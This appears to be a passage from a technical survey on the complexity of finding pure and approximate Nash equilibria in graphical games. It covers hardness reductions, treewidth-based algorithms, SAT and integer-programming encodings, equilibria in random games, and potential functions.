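Gottlob and colleagues had proved hardness earlier, with three neighbours and three actions, and without pennies players. Their game has one player for each variable and one for each clause, and each can play "true", "false" or a third action, u. If a clause is false, its player does best by playing u, and the neighbouring variable players then do best by playing u too. The clause player now prefers "false", which makes the variable players return to truth values. If the clause is still false, the cycle repeats, so play can settle only when every clause is true. Each solution of the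 formula corresponds to exactly one equilibrium, so counting the equilibria of a game is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

They also showed that the problem's complexity depends on whether the payoffs are written as tables. Suppose a single player, T, checks a whole formula with n variables, and another player, H, plays matching pennies with T when the formula is false. The graph is a tree with T at the center. If the game's description gives T's payoff as a formula, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even though the graph is a tree. If it gives the payoff as a table, the table has 2^(n+2) entries, and an algorithm can read them all in time polynomial in the size of the input.

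The problem remains hard under several natural restrictions. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer, in *Equilibria of Graphical Games with Symmetries*, studied four kinds of symmetry in how a player's payoff responds to her neighbours' actions, and found the problem NP-hard for all four. Action-graph games are another short way of writing down a game, using a graph whose vertices are actions instead of players. A player's payoff depends on the action she chooses and on how many players choose each neighbouring action. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2008) proves, again with a pair of pennies players, that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for these games even if the action graph has treewidth 1.

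Perhaps surprisingly, the problem stays hard even when players only have to avoid their worst action. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied games whose payoffs are given by Boolean circuits. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a profile in which no player chooses an action that is strictly worse for her than all the others. This holds for every fixed number of actions from two upwards. With two actions the condition is the same as a pure equilibrium, but with ten it is far weaker.

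Letting players choose any action from the best fraction β of their options makes the problem easier only if some players may break this rule. Suppose at least a fraction α of the players must follow it. Ahunbay and colleagues found that a randomised algorithm can find such a profile in polynomial time if α ≤ β, and that finding one is NP-hard if α > β. The easy case matches what random play achieves, since a player who picks an action uniformly at random has a chance of at least β of following the rule. With ten actions, it is easy to find a profile in which 90% of the players avoid their worst action, but hard to find one in which 11% play a best response.

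Avoiding worst responses can be easier in graphical games than in games represented by circuits. Ahunbay and colleagues describe a class of graphical games with many actions in which there is always a profile where no player plays a worst response, and a randomised algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Deciding whether these games have a pure equilibrium is still NP-complete.

### Equilibria that groups cannot upset

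In a pure equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their action alone. The equilibrium is strong if there is also no group of players who can change their actions together and all gain. In the coordination game with payoffs of 1 for (A, A) and 2 for (B, B), both are pure equilibria, but only (B, B) is strong.

Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has a strong equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This makes it harder than deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium, which is in NP, unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal, and researchers believe they are not. A typical problem in Σ₂ᵖ is to decide whether we can set some of a formula's variables so that the formula is true however the rest are set. In a typical NP problem, we can choose the values of all the variables.

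Their simplest proof extends the game with T and H. Call the players for our variables setters and the players for the opponent's variables spoilers. T can play "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and H can play "good" or "bad". The payoffs are as follows:

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Setter | always 1 |
| Spoiler | 1 if T plays "satisfied", 2 if T plays "unsatisfied" |
| H | 1 for "good" when T plays "satisfied" or "bad" when T plays "unsatisfied", otherwise 0 |
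| T, formula true | 1 for "satisfied", 0 for "unsatisfied" |
| T, formula false | 2 for "unsatisfied" if H plays "good", 1 for "satisfied" if H plays "bad", otherwise 0 |

If the formula is false, one of T and H always wants to switch, as in matching pennies. In any pure equilibrium the formula is therefore true, T plays "satisfied", H plays "good" and everybody gets 1. Nobody can improve on this alone. But if the spoilers can make the formula false, they and T can switch together, with T playing "unsatisfied", and each gets 2. The setters and H can never get more than 1, so they would not join such a group. The equilibrium is therefore strong exactly when the setters' choice leaves the spoilers no way to make the formula false.

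In this version a formula gives T's payoff. Gottlob and colleagues divide T's work among a tree of players who each evaluate a small part of the formula, so the result also holds for games with payoffs written as tables and at most three neighbours per player.

Even testing whether a given profile is a strong equilibrium is hard, because there are about 2^n groups of players to consider. Gottlob and colleagues proved that this test is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as showing that a Boolean formula has no solution. Games of hypertree width 1 are among the easy ones for ordinary pure equilibria. In these games, testing a profile for strong equilibrium takes only polynomial time, but deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is still NP-complete.

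### Which graphs allow hard games

In the proofs so far, the person who builds the game chooses both the graph and the payoffs. Often the graph is fixed in advance, as with a street map or an organisation chart, and the question is whether its shape alone makes the game easy to solve. Jiang and Safari settled this question for classes of graphs with bounded neighbourhood size.

Their criterion is the treewidth of the graph left after repeatedly removing players whose actions don't affect any other remaining player's payoff. These removals don't change whether a pure equilibrium exists, because a removed player can always choose a best reply without affecting the players who remain.

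Take any class of graphs that a computer could list one by one and in which Δ is bounded. Assume also that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm. Jiang and Safari proved that the following three statements are then either all true or all false:

- An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a game on these graphs has a pure equilibrium.
- An algorithm can decide it in f(G) times a polynomial in the size of the game, where G is the graph and f may grow arbitrarily fast.
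- The treewidth of the graphs left after the removals is bounded.

The second statement makes the theorem much stronger. If the remaining treewidth is unbounded, no algorithm can solve every game on the graph quickly regardless of how many actions the players have, even if it first spends a huge amount of time studying the graph.

Table passing shows that the problem is easy when the treewidth is bounded. The other half of the proof uses a theorem by Grohe about constraint problems where we fix which variables appear together in constraints, but not which combinations of values the constraints allow. For the patterns of constraints that arise here, the theorem implies, under the same assumption, that if their treewidth is unbounded, no polynomial-time algorithm solves all the resulting problems.

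Jiang and Safari therefore had to turn any constraint problem with one constraint per neighbourhood into a game on the same graph. Adding checkers or pennies players would have changed the graph, so they gave each player two extra actions that signal failure. A player gets a high payoff if she and her neighbours choose a combination that her constraint allows. If her neighbours' choices leave her no allowed value, her best reply is to signal failure. Anyone whose payoff depends on her then has to signal failure too, and so on.

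The failure spreads until it reaches a group of players who all influence one another, directly or through others, and who influence nobody outside the group. Every remaining player influences somebody, so this group has at least two members and contains a cycle. One player on the cycle wants to signal the opposite of the player before her, and all the others want to copy the player before them. They cannot all get what they want, because following these preferences once round the cycle would require the first player to signal the opposite of her own signal. A cycle of two players is matching pennies. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium only if the constraint problem has a solution.

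The theorem applies even to graphs as orderly as square grids, which have small neighbourhoods but unbounded treewidth. Under the assumption above, no polynomial-time algorithm works for all games on these grids if the payoffs are arbitrary and the number of actions can grow.

Identical payoff tables can make some games on graphs of large treewidth easy to solve. In an example adapted from Jiang and Safari, there are 10 players of type L, 10 of type R, and, for each pair of an L and an R, one player of type X and one of type Y. The payoff of each X depends on her own action and those of the L, the R and the Y in her pair, and the payoff of each Y depends on her own action and those of the L, the R and the X. The payoffs of the L and R players depend only on their own actions. The graph has treewidth at least 10, and removing players on whom nobody depends does not simplify it, because the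 X and Y in each pair depend on each other. But if all players of the same type have the same payoff table, we only need to solve the game for one L, one R, one X and one Y. If these four have an equilibrium, all 220 players can copy it. If they have none, neither does the full game, because the four players depend on nobody else.

### A flawed algorithm

Jiang and Safari's theorem leaves open how the running time should depend on Δ when the number of actions is small. In 2015, Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed an algorithm that runs in time m^tw times a polynomial in the size of the game, instead of the standard m^((Δ+1)tw). Other researchers accepted this as the best known result until Lampis and Lu showed that the claim was wrong.

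Deciding whether a graphical game has a pure Nash equilibrium is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the treewidth tw, even if every player has only two actions. An algorithm that solves two-action games in 2^tw times polynomial time would therefore imply FPT = W[1].

The proof starts from a version of the mutual-friends problem called Multicolored Clique. There are k towns with n people each, and the question is whether we can pick one person from each town so that all k are friends with one another. Like the original problem, it is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter.

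To turn this into a game, Lampis and Lu give each town about log₂ n players, whose choices of 0 or 1 give the number of one of its residents in binary. Any choice is a best response for these players. Each pair of towns also gets a checker, who plays 1 exactly when the two chosen residents are friends, and two matching-pennies players, who can both play best responses only if the checker plays 1. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when there are k mutual friends, one from each town.

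For five towns of 1,000 people, the game has 50 players who spell out residents. Each of the 10 pairs of towns adds a checker and two pennies players, for another 30 players. Each checker has 20 spelling players and 2 pennies players as neighbours, so her table has 2^23, or about 8.4 million, entries. That is large but manageable, while there are 10^15 ways to choose one person from each town.

Every edge of this graph has a checker or a pennies player at one end, so these players form a vertex cover, a set of vertices that touches every edge. A graph's treewidth is never more than the size of its smallest vertex cover, so the treewidth here is at most 30. If each town had a million people, the checkers would have about twice as many neighbours, but the bound would still be 30.

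The factor Δ probably cannot be removed from the exponent of the standard bound. In the games that encode the search for k mutual friends, Δ is about 2 log₂ n, so 2^Δ is about n² and the payoff tables have polynomial size. The standard bound multiplies Δ by the treewidth in the exponent, which turns n² into a power of n that grows with k. An algorithm that avoided this multiplication would find the k mutual friends in time f(k) times a polynomial in n, which researchers believe is impossible.

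Lampis and Lu also traced the error to a particular step. The 2015 algorithm works through a tree decomposition and forgets players once it has passed all the bags that contain them. For each player still in the bag, it records her action and her best reply to the neighbours it has already forgotten, but her best reply also depends on the neighbours it has not reached yet. To account for them, the algorithm would need a separate version of her payoff table for each combination of the forgotten neighbours' actions, and the claimed running time does not include that work.

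The following game, with four players and two actions each, has no pure equilibrium. Ann and Dora are content with any outcome. If they play the same action, Bea wants to match Cleo and Cleo wants to differ from Bea. Otherwise, Bea wants to differ from Cleo and Cleo wants to match Bea. Either way, Bea and Cleo are playing matching pennies, so exactly one of them is discontent in each of the 16 profiles.

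The graph has a tree decomposition with the bags {Ann, Bea, Cleo} and {Bea, Cleo, Dora}. The algorithm drops Ann from its table before it adds Dora, so at that point it cannot rule out any pair of actions for Bea and Cleo. When it adds Dora, its table no longer records Ann's action, so it cannot check whether Ann and Dora agree. It therefore rules out nothing and wrongly reports an equilibrium. Table passing on the co-neighbour graph avoids this mistake because all four players appear in Bea's payoff table and so must share a bag. The algorithm then checks all 16 profiles and eliminates every one.

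Thomas and van Leeuwen also claimed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time on any graph if players have only two actions. Schoenebeck and Vadhan's circuit game, in which every player has two actions, rules this out unless P = NP.

### How far the exponent can fall

W[1]-hardness shows that the exponent must depend on Δ, but it does not determine how fast the exponent must grow with Δ. The best conversions in the previous section give exponents of ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋pw on a path decomposition and ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋tw on a tree decomposition. Lampis and Lu tested whether these are optimal using the pw-SETH, a hypothesis about logical formulas.

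We can draw a formula as a graph by joining any two variables that appear in the same clause. Given a path decomposition of this graph of width pw, we can decide whether the formula has a solution in time 2^pw times a polynomial, using dynamic programming along the decomposition. The pw-SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm can reduce the base below 2, for example to 1.99^pw times a polynomial. It is a safer assumption than the better-known Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the number of variables instead of the pathwidth. The pathwidth is always smaller than the number of variables, so an algorithm that broke the pw-SETH would also break the SETH.

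Lampis and Lu proved that any improvement to their pathwidth algorithm would break the pw-SETH when Δ is odd and at least 3. Their reduction starts from a constraint problem in which each variable has m possible values and each constraint covers at most three variables. Each bag of the path decomposition becomes a row of players, one for each variable in the bag, and checkers and pennies players enforce the constraints. A variable that appears in several bags has a copy in each of those rows, so the game must also force all the copies to play the same action.

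Proving that the known algorithm for games is optimal when Δ = 3 requires hard games with half the pathwidth of the constraint problem, because the algorithm's exponent is twice the game's pathwidth. The obvious method, in which each player compares herself with her copy in the next row, gives games with about the same pathwidth as the constraint problem, so the resulting lower bound is too weak to match the algorithm's running time.

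Lampis and Lu force players to agree with their copies in the next row by dividing each row into pairs and making one player in each pair, the pivot, responsible for both. The pivot's payoff depends on her partner, her own copy and her partner's copy. If her partner agrees with the partner's copy, the pivot wants to agree with her own copy, and otherwise she wants to disagree with it. Two players in a game of matching pennies are both content only if the pivot agrees with her copy. An equilibrium therefore requires both players in the pair to agree with their copies.

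The pivots alone now separate each row from the next, so an algorithm can stop tracking their partners, and the pathwidth halves. Pivots with more neighbours can handle larger groups. If Δ = 2k − 1, each pivot can handle k players, including itself, and a constraint problem of pathwidth pw becomes a game of pathwidth at most pw/k + 7.

For example, let m = 2 and Δ = 3, and take a constraint problem of pathwidth 1,000. The resulting game has pathwidth at most 507, so the known algorithm for games has a leading factor of 2^(2 × 507) = 2^1014, compared with 2^1000 for solving the constraint problem directly. An algorithm that reduced the multiplier in the exponent from 2 to 1.9 would have a factor of about 2^963, and converting the constraint problem into a game would then be faster than solving it directly. The game's pathwidth bound is 7 more than half the constraint problem's pathwidth, and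 this difference matters less as the pathwidth grows.

Conversely, if the pw-SETH is false, there is a faster pathwidth algorithm for games. Lampis showed earlier that in this case constraint problems of small pathwidth can be solved faster. The algorithms for games turn the game into a constraint problem on the co-neighbour graph, so they would become faster too. Improving the pathwidth algorithm for games is therefore equivalent to refuting the pw-SETH.

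An improvement for a single case, such as two actions and three neighbours, would therefore refute the pw-SETH and so lead to improvements for every other number of actions and neighbours. The same holds for the algorithm based on cutwidth, with its factor of m^ctw. In that case, the obvious reduction, which compares each player with her own copy, is enough.

For treewidth, there is a gap between the running time of the best known algorithm and the lower bound. The lower bound for pathwidth also applies to treewidth, because treewidth is never larger than pathwidth. There is also a gap on path decompositions when Δ is even, because the reduction works only for odd Δ and the best available lower bound is therefore the one for Δ − 1. The table shows the multiplier of the width in the exponent of m.

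| Δ | Lower bound under the pw-SETH | Best algorithm, pathwidth | Best algorithm, treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

A better conversion between decompositions cannot close the gap for treewidth, because Lampis and Lu constructed graphs whose co-neighbour graphs have almost 2Δ/3 times the treewidth of the graphs themselves. Passing tables on the co-neighbour graph therefore needs roughly the known exponent, so a faster algorithm would have to use a different method.

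It is also possible that no faster algorithm exists and the lower bound is too weak. Almost all problems studied so far are equally hard for pathwidth and treewidth, which suggests that the algorithm can be improved. But Lampis and Lu suspect that finding pure equilibria may be one of the rare exceptions, because a player's neighbours can be split among three branches of a tree but only between the two directions of a path.

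## Searching for exact or near equilibria when the graph is far from a tree

On a 30 × 30 grid with two actions per player, the lowest table-passing bound, which uses cutwidth, has a factor of about 2^62, although the game takes fewer than 29,000 numbers to write down. A more practical approach for such a game is to translate it into input for a general-purpose solver, which discards large parts of the search space. The worst case is still exponential because the problem is NP-complete, but many games of this size are far from the worst case. If no equilibrium exists, the same solvers can search for a near equilibrium.

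### One clause for each forbidden local profile

Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal proposed translating the search for a pure equilibrium into satisfiability in 2007, and Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues wrote the translation out in full in *A Study on the Stability and Efficiency of Graphical Games* (2013). For each player i and action a, a Boolean variable x(i, a) is true if i plays a. One group of clauses makes each player choose exactly one action by requiring that at least one of her variables is true and that no two are. The other group has one clause for each local profile in which a player is discontent, and that clause forbids the profile.

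In the four-player path game from the section on table passing, A wants to copy B. A is discontent if she plays 0 and B plays 1, so the formula contains the clause "not x(A, 0) or not x(B, 1)", and a similar clause covers the opposite case. B is discontent in four of her eight local profiles, and one of the resulting clauses is "not x(A, 0) or not x(B, 0) or not x(C, 1)". The formula for the whole game has 8 variables and 20 clauses, and its only satisfying assignment corresponds to the equilibrium (0, 0, 0, 1).

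If the payoffs have no ties, the encoding of the 30 × 30 grid has 1,800 variables and 15,256 clauses. A satisfiability solver either finds a satisfying assignment, which gives an equilibrium, or proves that no equilibrium exists.

The encoding also works for approximate equilibria, in which no player can multiply her payoff by more than 1 + ε by changing her action alone. For a fixed ε, we forbid only the local profiles in which a player could gain more than that. To find the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists, we run the solver repeatedly and halve the range of possible values each time, so ten runs narrow it about a thousandfold.

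### Counting discontented players with an integer programme

When a satisfiability solver finds no equilibrium, we don't learn how close the game came to having one. Ismaili and colleagues therefore also wrote the problem as an integer programme, which minimises a sum subject to linear constraints on whole-number variables. The programme uses the same variables x(i, a), now equal to 0 or 1, and each player's variables must add up to 1. Each player i also has a number ρ(i) between 0 and 1 that records whether she is discontent.

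For the forbidden profile in which A and B play 0 and C plays 1, the constraint is

x(A, 0) + x(B, 0) + x(C, 1) ≤ 2 + ρ(B).

If all three players make these choices, the left side is 3 and ρ(B) must be 1. Otherwise the left side is at most 2 and ρ(B) can be 0. In general, the constant on the right is the number of players in the constraint minus one. The programme minimises the sum of the ρ(i), so its optimum is the smallest possible number of discontented players. An equilibrium exists exactly when the optimum is 0.

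Ismaili and colleagues timed three methods on square grids with two actions per player: the satisfiability solver miniSAT, the integer-programming solver Gurobi, and the junction tree algorithm. MiniSAT took almost no time and was much faster than the other two. Integer-programming solvers first allow fractions and use the result as a bound on the true optimum. Here, setting every x(i, a) to 1/m satisfies every constraint with all the ρ(i) at 0, so the integer programme is slow because its first bound is always 0 and gives the search no guidance.

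These timings are over a decade old, and newer ones for graphical games are hard to find, so the margins are weak evidence about today's solvers. Satisfiability still suits the yes-or-no question and the search for the smallest ε, while the integer programme suits counting discontented players. On paths and trees, table passing can do the counting instead, if each table entry records the smallest number of discontented players so far.

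Both encodings grow with the payoff tables, which is a problem on dense graphs. In a two-action game, a player with 20 neighbours has about a million forbidden local profiles. Ismaili and colleagues suggest a cutting-plane method. The solver starts without the constraints for forbidden profiles, finds a solution, adds only the constraints that this solution violates, which are quick to find, and then solves again.

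### How often a random game has an equilibrium

Before running a solver, it helps to know what answer to expect. Researchers have studied this by drawing every payoff independently from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011) analysed random graphical games with two actions per player in *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games*. In any given profile, each player is playing a best response with probability 1/2, independently of the others, because each has her own random payoff table. With n players, the profile is therefore an equilibrium with probability 2^−n. There are 2^n profiles, so the expected number of equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the graph.

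The same average number of equilibria can come from very different distributions. On a long path, almost all games have no equilibrium and a few have a great many. On a dense random graph, the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability of exactly k equilibria approaches 1/(e·k!). About 37% of games then have no equilibrium, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more, so the probability that at least one exists is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

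The Poisson distribution describes the number of successes in a very large number of unlikely and almost independent trials, which here are the profiles. If the profiles were fully independent, the chance that none is an equilibrium would be (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n), which approaches 1/e. Two profiles can depend on each other only if some player's neighbours all act the same way in both, because only then do her payoffs in both come from the same column of her table. For a player with d neighbours, this holds for a fraction 2^−d of the other profiles. If all n players have at least d neighbours, each profile can therefore depend on at most a fraction n·2^−d of the others, which tends to 0 as n grows if d is clearly more than log₂ n.

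Daskalakis and colleagues made this precise for random graphs in which each pair of players is joined with the same probability. The Poisson limit holds if the average number of neighbours exceeds 2 ln n by a constant factor. If the average is below ½ ln n by a constant factor, the probability that an equilibrium exists goes to 0, unless the graph has hardly any edges. With no edges, every player takes her favourite action, so an equilibrium always exists. For 1,000 players the thresholds are about 13.8 and 3.5 neighbours. Daskalakis and colleagues left open what happens between the two thresholds.

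Searching the dense case also takes a lot of computation. When players have 2 ln n neighbours on average, a few have many more, and their tables make up most of the total table size. The satisfiability encoding has roughly 600,000 clauses for 100 players and 900 million for 1,000.

### Why sparse random games fail

In a sparse graph, a single pair of neighbours can rule out a pure equilibrium. Suppose that, whatever their other neighbours do, one player wants to copy the other, who wants to differ. They are then playing matching pennies, so in every profile one of them wants to switch actions.

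On a path, each player in such a pair has one other neighbour, so her table has four columns. She wants to copy her partner in all four with probability 1/16, and the partner wants to differ in all four with probability 1/16. Either player can take either role, so the chance is 2/256 = 1/128 for each pair. A path of 1,000 players contains 500 separate pairs, and the chance that none of them is playing matching pennies is about 2%. The chance of an equilibrium is even smaller, because longer stretches of the path can also rule one out. In experiments by Ismaili and colleagues, the chance of an equilibrium was practically 0 from about 100 players.

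Such a pair is also a short proof that no equilibrium exists. Daskalakis and colleagues gave a fast algorithm that looks for such a pair, and it succeeds with high probability on large graphs with small neighbourhoods. Checking all the edges before calling a solver takes very little computation.

The same reasoning shows that the probability of an equilibrium tends to 0 on very large grids, but conflicts between pairs take effect only at much larger sizes there. Players inside a grid have four neighbours, so with two actions the chance that a given pair conflicts in every profile is only about 1 in 2 billion. Ismaili and colleagues nevertheless saw the probability of an equilibrium fall towards 0 on grids of a few hundred players with two or three actions, so conflicts among more than two players must cause most of that decline. With four actions, the probability appeared to settle at 1 −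 1/e, which they took as evidence that it does not tend to 0 on such grids. But it must eventually fall, because for any fixed numbers of actions and neighbours each pair has some positive chance of conflicting in every profile, and the number of separate pairs grows without limit as the grid grows. For four actions, the simplest conflict of this kind has a chance of around 10^−308 per pair, so no experiment could detect it.

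All of this assumes that payoffs never tie. If a player is indifferent in each column with probability q, her action in a given profile is a best response with probability (1 + q)/2, and the expected number of equilibria rises from 1 to (1 + q)^n. With 1,000 players and ties in 1% of columns, the expected number is about 21,000. According to *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025), Amiet and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for the number of equilibria in games where many two-action players all interact and payoffs can tie. Games whose payoffs come from a short list, such as 0 and 1, can therefore be much more likely to have an equilibrium than the 63% figure suggests.

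### How close the best profile comes

Ismaili and colleagues asked how close a game can come to equilibrium when no exact equilibrium exists. They drew payoffs uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 500 to 1,500 games for each combination of graph and number of actions, typically with 100 players or more. For each game they computed the smallest possible number of discontented players and, separately, the smallest ε for which an ε-approximate equilibrium exists.

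| Graph | Chance of an exact equilibrium in larger games | Smallest share of discontented players | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths and binary trees | falls to 0 for any number of actions | 3% to 6% | on a 200-player path, about 50% with 2 actions and under 10% with 4 |
| Square grids | falls to 0 with 2 or 3 actions, about 63% with 4 | under 2% | falls towards 0 with 3 or 4 actions, but not with 2 |
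| Random graphs of medium density | falls to 0 for any number of actions | under 2% | larger than on grids |

On a path of 200 players, fixing the actions of about 10 would be enough to make all the others content. This share stays roughly constant as the path grows, which makes sense if conflicts appear at a steady rate along its length.

Extra actions reduce ε on paths without reducing the number of discontented players. With payoffs drawn uniformly, a player's second-best action gives on average half the payoff of her best if she has two actions, and three quarters if she has four, so a discontented player loses less when there are more actions. The figures for ε depend on the payoff distribution, but the number of discontented players depends only on which replies are best.

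The small values of ε should not be extrapolated to much larger games. Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina (2018), in *Statistical physics approach to graphical games*, studied random two-action games on graphs where every player has the same number of neighbours. They measured ε as a difference in payoff, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The smallest ε for which their method found solutions increased with the number of players and reaches 1 in the limit, where every profile qualifies. The cause is again matching pennies, because in a large enough graph some pair plays it for stakes close to the maximum. Since ε must cover every player, the worst pair limits how small it can be. In very large sparse games it is therefore more sensible to allow a few discontented players than to allow everybody a small gain from deviating.

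For games that do have solutions, Ramezanpour and colleagues tested a heuristic called reinforced belief propagation. Neighbours exchange estimates of how likely each action is in an equilibrium, and the algorithm gradually pushes each player towards the action her estimates favour. They compared its success rate with an older message-passing method's on 100 games with three neighbours per player. Letting discontented players switch to their best replies did not reach a solution on these games.

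They also hid an equilibrium in a random game by picking a profile and swapping payoffs wherever a player would have gained by switching. Planting one equilibrium creates exponentially many. Two neighbours who both switch away from the planted profile have a fixed chance of reaching another equilibrium, and a large graph has many such pairs that don't affect one another. Planted games can therefore be much easier than random games that happen to have an equilibrium, so they can mislead anyone testing a solver.

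None of these results carries over to games that somebody designs to be difficult, where even approximate pure equilibria are NP-hard to find.

### Letting players randomise

If players can randomise, an equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty is computing it. The relevant complexity class is PPAD, which contains search problems where a solution must exist for the same reason that a path with a beginning must have an end. Researchers believe the hardest problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm.

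Allowing randomised strategies can even make an equilibrium harder to find. Lampis and Lu point out that finding a randomised equilibrium is PPAD-hard on graphs of pathwidth 2, where table passing finds pure equilibria in polynomial time. Table passing relies on listing each player's possible actions, and a table can't list every probability a player might use.

Allowing approximate equilibria does not always make the problem easy. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each player may fall short of her best reply by some fixed amount. If every player has two actions and chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, ignoring the payoffs, each falls short by at most 1/2, because her expected payoff is the average of what the two actions would give her. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved that guaranteeing any fixed amount below 1/2 is PPAD-hard in graphical games, as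 recounted in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). So unless PPAD problems are easy, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on coin tossing.

Somewhat better guarantees are known for polymatrix games, where a player's payoff is a sum over her edges. For two actions per player, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with a shortfall of at most 0.191, compared with 0.2 before.

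When players have many actions, it may be impossible to guarantee a shortfall of even 1/2 in polynomial time. Deligkas and his co-authors had conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm could do so in every graphical game. Deng and colleagues showed that this conjecture is false if the central problem in PPAD takes nearly exponential time. Under that assumption, for every shortfall below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee it. This result applies to graphical games because a game with a fixed number of players is a graphical game with small neighbourhoods, in which all players are neighbours.

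Another relaxation requires only that all but a share δ of the players come within ε of their best replies. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that finding even such a profile is PPAD-hard for some fixed positive ε and δ. In October 2026 OpenAI released a preprint, generated with one of its models, that reports a proof. The conjectured hardness covers polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) relies on a stronger conjecture, that the task takes time nearly exponential in the number of players on such graphs.

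The conjecture concerns some fixed δ, which may be tiny, and nobody knows how large δ can be before the problem becomes easy. On the algorithmic side, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos gave a polynomial-time algorithm for graphical games in which each player depends on at most two others and the number of actions is fixed. It satisfies at least 3/4 of the players, minus a fraction that vanishes as the game grows.

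Their algorithm first sets aside some players so that the rest split into small groups. Within a group, every player influences every other, directly or through others, while influence between groups runs in one direction only. The algorithm gives the set-aside players arbitrary actions and then works through the groups in order of influence, so that everything outside a group that affects it is already fixed when its turn comes. The group has a randomised equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and because the group is small, exhaustive search can find one to within any fixed tolerance. Only the set-aside players may be able to gain more than this tolerance by deviating. The equilibrium has to allow randomising because a group that plays matching pennies has no pure equilibrium.

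If n₂ of the n players depend on exactly two others and groups may have up to λ players, the algorithm sacrifices at most n₂/4 + 4n/(λ + 1) players. For 10,000 players who each depend on two others and groups of up to 39, it sacrifices at most 2,500 + 1,000 = 3,500 players, so the guarantee is 65%. A guarantee close to 75% requires larger groups, and the search time within a group grows exponentially with its size. The result does not cover grids, where most players depend on four others.

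### Avoiding only the worst action

A weaker requirement than pure equilibrium is a pure-strategy profile in which no player uses their strictly worst action. Finding such a profile is in general as hard as finding a pure equilibrium, but Ahunbay and colleagues proved that one always exists in graphical games if m ≥ e(Δ² + 1), where m is the number of actions per player, Δ is the maximum degree of the graph and e ≈ 2.718.

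The proof uses the Lovász local lemma. By this lemma, if each bad event in a collection has probability at most p and depends on at most D of the others, and e·p·(D + 1) ≤ 1, there is a positive chance that none of them happens. Suppose every player chooses an action uniformly at random, and let the bad event for a player be that she plays her strictly worst action given the others' choices. Whatever the others do, she has at most one such action, so p is at most 1/m. Her event can depend on another player's event only if their neighbourhoods overlap, which means that the two are at most two steps apart. At most Δ players are one step away from her and at most Δ(Δ − 1) are two steps away, so D is at most Δ². The lemma therefore applies when m ≥ e(Δ² + 1).

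The bound requires each player to have at least 14 actions if players have two neighbours, 28 if they have three and 47 if they have four. An algorithm by Moser and Tardos turns the proof into a search. It starts from a random profile and, as long as some player is playing her worst action, draws new random actions for her and her neighbours. It finishes in expected polynomial time.

In the same class of games, the difficulty of finding an exact equilibrium depends on the number of actions. With 27 actions or fewer, the condition allows at most two neighbours per player, so the graph consists of paths and cycles and a pure equilibrium is easy to find or rule out. With 28 or more, players can have three neighbours, and deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Ahunbay and colleagues prove this by taking the hard games of Gottlob and colleagues, which have three neighbours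 per player and at most three actions, and copying actions until there are enough.

Copying actions can also make the relaxed condition trivial. An action with an identical copy is never strictly worse than all the others, so if every action has a copy, every profile satisfies the condition. The guarantee is more meaningful when the actions differ, but a player with 28 actions may still play her second-worst. On a grid, where the bound requires 47 actions, each inner player's payoff table would have 47^5 entries, about 229 million, so the method is practical only if the payoffs come from a formula.

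## Finding an equilibrium by letting players improve in turn

A solver needs the payoff tables of the whole game, but in many games the players can find an equilibrium without a solver. From any starting profile, a player who can gain by changing her action does so, then another player does the same, and so on until nobody can gain. The final profile is a pure equilibrium. This process always stops in coordination and cut games on undirected graphs, but it never stops in matching pennies. How long it takes depends mainly on the edge weights. It is short if they are all equal, but it can be impractically long if they vary widely.

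### A number that every improvement raises

A potential function rises whenever a single player improves her own payoff. It is exact if it always changes by the same amount as that player's payoff.

Every finite game with a potential function has a pure equilibrium. No player can gain by switching from a profile where the potential is highest, because a gain would raise the potential above its maximum. Letting players improve in turn also finds an equilibrium. Each improvement raises the potential, so play never returns to an earlier profile, and it must stop because there are finitely many profiles.

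The converse also holds. If improvement always stops in a finite game, we can give each profile the number −L, where L is the length of the longest run of improvements starting there. Each improving step shortens the longest remaining run by at least one step, so the number rises.

Suppose each edge of a coordination or cut game has a weight, which both ends receive if the edge is satisfied, meaning that their actions match or differ as the game requires. The potential is then the total weight of the satisfied edges:

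Φ(s) = sum of w(i, j) over all edges {i, j} satisfied in profile s.

A player who switches affects only her own edges, so Φ changes by exactly as much as her payoff. Every satisfied edge adds to two players' payoffs, so Φ is half the welfare. A profile with the highest welfare therefore also maximizes Φ and is an equilibrium.

The same potential works if some edges reward matching and others reward differing. It also works in network coordination games, where each edge has its own payoff table and both players receive the same amount from it. Despite the name, this class includes cut games. If players also have personal preferences among their actions, Φ also includes the payoffs from those preferences.

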